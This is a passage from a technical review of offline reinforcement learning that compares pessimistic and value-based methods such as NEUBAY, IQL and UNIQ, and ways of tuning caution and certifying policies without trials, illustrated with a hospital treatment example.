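The choice between the two objectives also depends on preference. Xiao and colleagues point out that decision theorists have shown that choosing by the worst case follows from axioms that include aversion to uncertainty. A company that makes hundreds of unrelated decisions may care mainly about the average, because its errors tend to cancel out. A hospital that gives B to 1,000 patients can't rely on this, because any error in its estimate of B affects all of them.

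### Policies that learn as they act

A Bayesian policy can also use what it observes after training. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two actions 100 times. The records contain only one of the actions, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always takes the recorded action and averages a reward of 0.50 per choice. Without a penalty, it learns to try the other action briefly and then stay with whichever is better.

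Suppose the agent tries the unrecorded action ten times. If that action succeeds 90% of the time, the agent earns about 0.90 per choice, and if it succeeds 10% of the time, the agent earns about 0.46. When all success rates are equally likely, the average is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the cautious agent. In their simulation, Ni and colleagues also found a small loss when the unrecorded action was worse and a clear gain when it was better.

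This agent doesn't need new training, because its policy already specifies how to react to what happens, but it does experiment. A hospital that followed such a policy would have to give some patients an untested treatment, and the gain depends on being able to use the result for later patients.

Ni and colleagues extend the idea to robot tasks with a method called NEUBAY, which they first released in December 2025:

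1. Train 100 neural networks to predict the reward and the next state. Together they serve as a rough posterior.
2. Start from a recorded state and its history, and pick one network at random to simulate what happens next. Keep the same network for the whole run.
3. End the run if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.
4. Train a policy with a memory on both recorded and simulated data, without a penalty for uncertainty.

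The long simulated runs limit overestimation, which is part of the penalty's role. Each run ends after $H$ steps with an estimate of all later rewards, the part of the training target most likely to be overestimated. This estimate is weighted by $\gamma^H$, so its errors matter less in longer runs. With $\gamma=0.99$, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, but only 8 after 256.

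Prediction errors build up over long runs. Ni and colleagues limit them with step 3 and with *layer normalisation*, a rescaling inside the network that bounds the size of each predicted change in the state. In 21 of the 23 tasks that last 1,000 steps, the cutoff for the longest quarter of runs was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task.

Step 3 gives NEUBAY some caution, and its threshold has to be set correctly. When Ni and colleagues ended runs at the 90th percentile of the disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, the average score on the D4RL movement tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The runs became too short, and the value estimates were far too high.

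### Where conservative methods still win

The movement tasks among NEUBAY's test data sets use simulated robots that run, hop or walk. In the Adroit tasks, a robot handles objects, and some of the data come from human demonstrations. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative method or, for Adroit and AntMaze, the best conservative method that learns a model of the environment.

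| Tasks | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average is lower in every row, but it is compared with the best of more than a dozen methods. Three of NEUBAY's seven record scores were statistically significant improvements.

The results depended strongly on data quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets, 5 of 7 medium-quality data sets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality data sets with narrow coverage. This agrees with the theory that caution helps most when the data cover one decent policy and little else.

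Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY, which tests caution more directly than comparing different methods does. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze exclude tasks where the score was zero.

| Penalty weight | D4RL movement | NeoRL movement | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
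| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A penalty never helped much on average, and a large one usually hurt performance. But on some data sets a penalty made a big difference. For example, the score on medium-quality data for the hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty weight varied between data sets, so no single setting gives all of these gains.

In AntMaze, conservative methods did much better than NEUBAY, yet adding a penalty made NEUBAY worse. The conservative methods' advantage probably comes from something other than the penalty. The test also favours a penalty weight of zero, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without a penalty and then left them unchanged.

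Learning during use may explain only part of NEUBAY's performance. When NEUBAY had no memory, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL movement tasks and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL movement tasks. In AntMaze, however, it fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

### Uneven penalties

The return lost to a penalty also depends on how the penalty varies across candidate policies. Equal penalties leave the ranking of policies unchanged, which is why CGRL found a good plan on the full puddle-world grid despite its vacuous bound.

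Weltevrede and colleagues found a related effect in their robot-arm experiment. They trained the networks on four arm positions, a quarter turn apart. The table gives the returns in other positions, both when the lowered training values preserved the task's rotational symmetry and when they broke it.

| Largest reduction in value | Return in new positions, symmetric | Return in new positions, asymmetric |
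|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With symmetric reductions, more pessimism gave better results, probably because larger reductions made the wrong actions easier to tell from the right ones. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that symmetric pessimism of any size can be harmless if the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that in some problems, a slightly pessimistic but asymmetric value function does worse than a very pessimistic symmetric one. In the last row of the table, the return with asymmetric reductions also fell to 0.51 in the training positions, so failure to generalise explains only part of the drop.

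The recorded data determine where a cautious method applies penalties. If a robot arm's data come from only one position, the method may penalise the same movement more heavily in other positions. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with IQL, a conservative method that learns values only from recorded actions. When trained on expert data from one position, IQL had a return of 0.49 across positions. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the return to 0.94. Training the network to give the same output for rotated scenes raised it to 0.98.

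The second technique helped most with weaker data. On data from a suboptimal policy, the return was 0.32 with neither technique, 0.61 with rotated copies and 0.85 with matching outputs. Both techniques require the designer to know the symmetry in advance. This is easy for a robot arm, but a hospital may not know which patients should respond in the same way. The study covers only one task, so it does not show that structure generally matters more than the amount of data.

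### A cautious start before learning online

When an agent trains on recorded data and then continues to learn by acting, a cautious initial policy can slow the later learning, because the agent stays where it already has data.

In the example with two treatments, suppose the hospital starts with A and keeps choosing by lower bounds. As records of A accumulate, its bound rises towards 0.70. B would then need 47 records to overtake it instead of 32, but it stays at 20 because nobody receives it. Giving B to 27 more patients would be enough if its average remained at 0.90, ignoring the wider margins that repeated checks require. If B's true mean were 0.30, this trial would lose 10.8 in total reward compared with giving those patients A. If B's true mean is 0.90, staying with A loses the same amount after 54 patients.

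*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several policies trained on the same data, ranging from one that maximised predicted return to one that minimised the model's uncertainty. Each policy then continued to learn online. The most pessimistic policy had the highest return when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did when the researchers changed the rewards and the way the robot moved. They found the same reversal in four settings with different tasks and data.

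A likely explanation is that the records are still a good guide when the task is unchanged, so exploration mostly wastes time. After a change, the familiar actions may no longer be good, and the optimistic policy is more likely to try others.

The proposed method, HiP3, trains a collection of policies that balance predicted return and uncertainty differently, which avoids having to choose one degree of caution in advance. During online learning, a simple learning rule picks one of these policies at each step, based on the current state and the rewards so far. In the reported experiments, HiP3 had the highest average return among the methods compared, on both unchanged and changed tasks. It needs online feedback to pick between policies, so it does not help a hospital that must choose a policy from its records alone.

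### Conditions that favour each approach

The conditions in this table can conflict. If a hospital has good doctors and a strict protocol, a cautious policy suits its records, but an excellent new drug with few records would be a reason to look at estimated values or run a trial.

| | Favours caution | Favours estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The records cover a good policy well and most others poorly | The records cover nearly all policies, good and bad |
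| Poorly recorded alternatives | Many | Few |
| Behaviour policy | Good and nearly deterministic | Poor or largely random |
| Available knowledge | A reliable limit on the errors | A reliable prior or an accurate model |
| Mistakes after adoption | Costly or hard to reverse | Cheap, quickly noticed and easy to correct |
| Aim | A guarantee for one important decision | A high average over many unrelated decisions |
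| Task in later online learning | The same as in the records | Different from the records |

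## Choosing the degree of caution without testing in the environment

Every cautious method has a setting that controls the size of its penalties, such as $\alpha$ in CQL, $\lambda$ in MOPO or $\beta$ in pessimistic value iteration. The values that theory gives are usually too large to be useful. An analyst could instead train policies with several settings and keep the one that performs best in the environment, but Buckman and colleagues point out that these trials collect new information, which the task doesn't allow.

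Researchers often tune offline algorithms by testing the learned policies in the environment. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers report results for the best settings, and CQL's developers tuned its step size this way. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025), Jackson, Berdica and colleagues argue that such tuning makes published scores hard to compare, because a higher score may just reflect more trials.

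Copying a published caution setting is risky. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares tuned methods on 114 data sets and finds that the ranking of algorithms can depend on which data sets are included. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that recorded data alone is realistically not enough to tune how closely a policy should follow the one that generated the data, and proposes a method that lets the user adjust this while the policy is in use.

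### Using the theoretical constant

The most direct option is to choose a confidence level and use the corresponding penalty from the theorem. This requires no tuning, but the theorem's assumptions must hold. It works for a single decision with well-sampled actions, but in longer tasks the published constants often make the bound vacuous.

Many analysts therefore shrink the penalty, which weakens the guarantee by an amount they can calculate. Hoeffding margins grow with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, so halving a margin raises the permitted failure probability from $\delta$ to $\delta^{1/4}$. In the example with treatments A and B, halving the margins raises each bound's permitted failure probability from 2.5% to 40%, and the joint confidence falls from 95% to about 20%. The bounds may hold more often than that, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution of rewards, but the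 theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Estimating returns on held-out records

The hospital can also set some records aside and use them to compare policies:

1. Divide the recorded stays into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train one policy on the training set for each penalty setting.
3. Estimate each policy's return from the validation set.
4. Keep the policy with the highest estimate.

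Importance sampling can provide the estimates for short stays. *Fitted Q evaluation* is a common choice for longer ones. It works like fitted Q iteration but uses the target $r+\gamma\hat Q(s',\pi)$ for a fixed policy $\pi$. Because this target has no maximum over actions, the method avoids one cause of overestimates, but it still has to extrapolate to treatments missing from the records.

Fitted Q evaluation also has its own settings, such as the type of regression. Jiang and Xie note that these remain untuned when an analyst uses the method to tune something else. Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg situation in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

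The evidence is still fairly encouraging. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine and colleagues (2020) found that performance depended strongly on the settings. When they carefully controlled the choice of learning algorithm and value estimator, they could rank policies reliably and pick one close to the best in the set. Jackson and colleagues point out that this study covered only imitation and two other methods, which newer algorithms have outperformed.

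Reusing the value estimates from training takes less computation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, ranks policies by their average estimated value at the end of training and keeps the top five. These estimates clearly separated good policies from bad ones. But they are a poor guide for choosing the penalty weight, because a larger penalty lowers the estimate even if the policy stays the same, as in the CQL example with two treatments. Choosing the weight with the highest estimate would therefore favour too little caution.

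### Choosing the highest lower bound

The hospital can apply pessimistic selection to the trained policies themselves, as Yin and colleagues describe for any finite list of policies. Suppose the hospital has trained three policies and uses held-out records to compute error margins that hold in both directions for all three at once.

| Policy | Estimated return | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
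| Trained without a penalty | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Trained with a moderate penalty | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Trained with a large penalty | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Doctors' current policy | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The hospital picks the policy trained with the moderate penalty. If the margins hold, that policy's return is at least 0.65 and the doctors' is at most 0.63, so switching to it is an improvement. The policy trained without a penalty could have a return as high as 0.89, so the hospital may be giving up as much as 0.24 by not choosing it.

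The training penalties can be heuristic here because the guarantee comes only from the held-out margins. The confidence level sets the size of those margins, which only have to cover four policies. Margins this small are hard to get. In Thomas and colleagues' advertising problem, even 2 million trajectories were barely enough to certify one policy.

### Comparing value functions by their Bellman errors

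Different settings of fitted Q evaluation produce different value functions for the same policy. The true value function has no Bellman error, so an analyst might choose the candidate with the smallest error on held-out transitions. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why the obvious measure fails. The average squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and its target $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi)$ equals

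$$\mathbb E\big[(Q-\mathcal T^\pi Q)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\gamma Q(s',\pi)\mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term is smaller for a function that gives similar values to all possible next states, even if those values are wrong, as in the earlier example of recovery and relapse.

One solution is to fit a separate regression to each candidate's Bellman error, but this adds settings to tune. Jiang and Xie's method, BVFT, avoids this by comparing two candidates at a time. It groups together all state-action pairs to which both candidates give nearly the same values. With values from 0 to 10 and steps of 0.1, this makes at most about 10,000 groups, regardless of the number of states. The data must cover the policy's path in this grouped version of the task, a condition that is hard to interpret. Zhang and Jiang report that selection based on BVFT worked well on Atari games. In tasks with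 continuous actions, poor value functions reduced its performance, so they combined it with off-policy evaluation.

van der Laan and colleagues propose *pairwise Bellman validation*, which needs only averages over held-out transitions:

1. For candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, average the product $(Q_i-Q_j)(s,a)\,[Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)]$.
2. Take the absolute value and subtract a penalty based on the average of $(Q_i-Q_j)^2$. This allows for the possibility that no candidate is exactly right.
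3. Score $Q_i$ by its largest result against any other candidate, and choose the candidate with the lowest score.

The method doesn't square the noisy difference in brackets, so the randomness of the next state averages out. If $Q_j$ is the true value function, $Q_i-Q_j$ is the error of $Q_i$. In the recovery example, the product averages 0.0625 per patient for the wrong values and 0 for the true ones. The penalty is the same for both, so the method picks the true values.

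The basic version assumes that errors in a value function are visible in its Bellman errors on the recorded data. A weighted version avoids this assumption but requires estimates of how often the policy would visit each state and action compared with how often they appear in the data. In tests on the hopping robot, the basic version was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method, LSTD-Tournament. The two performed about equally well on DeepOPE, another benchmark.

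These comparisons help an analyst choose an evaluator, but they don't provide a lower bound on the return. They are also unsuitable for choosing between penalised value functions. A penalty creates a Bellman error by design, so the comparison would tend to favour the least cautious function.

### A declared budget of real trials

If the hospital can run some trials, it can declare their number in advance and count them among the method's requirements. Jackson and colleagues propose a protocol in which researchers fix a range for each setting, use it for all data sets, and train policies with settings drawn from these ranges. A *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly tries the policy with the highest upper bound on its expected return, then divides the trials among eight of these policies. Each trial gives the return of only one run. The researchers report how well the selected policy performs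 for each number of trials.

This shows how much a method depends on tuning. Jackson and colleagues mention that Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also varied the number of trials in an earlier study and concluded that simple imitation outperformed the other methods.

A few trials per policy can eliminate very bad policies but can't distinguish between similar ones. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the hospital tests eight policies on five patients each. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of error of 0.76 for each policy's average return, with 95% confidence across all eight. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 289 patients per policy, or about 2,300 in total. A bandit algorithm needs fewer if some policies are clearly worse. The hospital could also use lower bounds on returns, estimated from its records, to exclude risky policies before the trials.

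Selection can continue after a policy is in use. The method in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts how well each candidate would perform after further training and continues with the one that has the highest upper bound, switching if another candidate's bound becomes higher. A complicated selection rule may not help. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, a linear rule for picking policies scored 82.1 on average, compared with 77.8 for a more flexible one.

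### Conformal calibration and UNIQ

*Conformal prediction* uses errors on held-out data to set a margin for new errors, without assuming a particular distribution. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses it to adjust caution separately for each state. The method sets aside 20% of the transitions and computes the prediction error for each:

$$e_i=\big|r_i+\gamma\bar V(s'_i)-\bar V(s_i)\big|,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average of several value networks. It then sorts these errors and takes the one at the 90% mark, $\hat q$. With 999 calibration transitions, $\hat q$ is the 900th smallest error.

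If a new transition comes from the same distribution as the calibration transitions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the error is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least 90%. This requires the transitions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

The 90% coverage applies to the prediction error for a single transition and does not bound the policy's return. It is also an average over all recorded states. If patients with failing kidneys make up 5% of the records, all their errors could exceed $\hat q$ without violating the coverage, and a new policy might bring far more patients into that state. Even if no error exceeded $\hat q$, the errors could add up to $\hat q/(1-\gamma)$ over the task, or $100\hat q$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

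UNIQ divides the spread of the networks' estimates in each state, $\sigma(s)$, by $\hat q$. When this ratio is small, the method bases the state's value on the better recorded actions, and when it is large, the value is closer to that of the average recorded action. UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa\sigma(s)$ from the values in its training targets, so the analyst still has to choose the penalty weight $\kappa$.

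The coverage statement does not apply to this ratio. For example, three networks could estimate every state's value, one always 2 too low, one exactly right, and one always 2 too high. In a deterministic environment, their average would have no prediction error, but their spread would be 1.6 everywhere. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. The method also recomputes $\hat q$ every 5,000 steps and uses it in further training, so the networks come to depend on the calibration data and the exchangeability assumption no longer strictly holds.

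On nine D4RL data sets, UNIQ had an average score of 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it modifies, and 92.9 for EDAC. It beat IQL on all nine, sometimes by very little. The UNIQ scores average three runs, and those of the other methods come from earlier publications. Upadhyay also tested different penalty weights, with one run for each entry:

| $\kappa$ | Runner, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, mixed | Walker, medium | Average |
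|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |

No penalty weight $\kappa$ is best on every data set, so the penalty still needs tuning even with calibration. For the main results, Upadhyay uses $\kappa=0$ on two data sets and 0.5 on the other seven, and reports choosing these values by validation returns on the calibration data. The transitions in that data come from the behaviour policy, and Upadhyay does not explain how they can be used to estimate a new policy's return.

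The paper reports an average of 59.4 for these choices on the four data sets in the table. However, two of the scores in this average match the row for $\kappa=1$, not $\kappa=0.5$. With the stated weights, the average would be about 57, no better than using $\kappa=0$ everywhere.

The benefit of calibration is also unclear. The paper reports that calibration raised the score on the hopper's mixed data from 16.1 to 59.3, but the uncalibrated run used $\kappa=1$ and the calibrated run used $\kappa=0$. With $\kappa=1$ in both, the calibrated run scored 13.7, slightly lower than the uncalibrated run.

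Conformal methods can also be applied directly to the return, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) uses them to construct intervals for the return under a new policy. Their coverage is only approximate and depends on errors in the learned model and in the weights that correct for the change of policy. Each interval is for the return of a single run, so for one patient it may have to include both 0 and 1, even if the hospital knows the policy's average return exactly.

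### Training and certifying on the same records

With any of these methods, the hospital needs separate data if it wants a guarantee for the final policy. Suppose there are 100 types of patient and two treatments, and every treatment succeeds half the time for every type. The hospital has 20 records for each combination and picks the treatment with the better average for each type. On the same records, the resulting policy appears to succeed about 56% of the time. A 95% Hoeffding lower bound that ignores the selection is about 54%, above the true rate of 50%. On the same number of new records, the average would be about 50% and the bound about 47%.

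The first bound is invalid because the training has already selected averages that were high by chance. To reuse the same records, the analyst would have to allow for all $2^{100}$ policies that the training could have produced. This lowers the bound to about 0.43, which is valid but looser than the bound from new records.

Held-out records have a similar problem if the hospital tests many policies on them. Suppose it tests 20 new policies that are no better than the current one, and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is

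$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

As with joint bounds, the remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*). Allowing 0.25% per test keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. With Hoeffding bounds, the correction widens the margins by about 41%, so the same precision requires twice as many records. The hospital could avoid the correction by choosing a single candidate on one part of the held-out records and testing only that one on the rest.

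### Checks on a claimed guarantee

A hospital can check the following points before it relies on a claimed guarantee:

1. Is the bound above the lowest possible return? If not, it is vacuous, though the ranking of the policies may still be useful.
2. Is it above the behaviour policy's return? If the doctors' policy has a return of 0.62, a bound of 0.50 for a new policy does not justify a change. If the doctors' return is itself an estimate, the hospital should compare the bound with its upper limit.
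3. Are the constants known or guessed? A guessed Lipschitz constant, or a penalty weight that worked on another data set, makes the guarantee conditional on the guess.
4. Does the bound hold for all candidates at once? The count must include policies that the analyst trained and discarded after seeing their test results.
5. Does the choice change if the penalty is halved or doubled? This takes more computation but no trials. In the example with treatments A and B, the pessimistic method picks A in both cases when B has 5 records. With 20 records of B, halving the penalty changes the choice to B, so the decision depends on how cautious the hospital wants to be. A stable choice can still be wrong if the penalties are uneven, as in the robot-arm experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues, because changing the weight scales them all in proportion.
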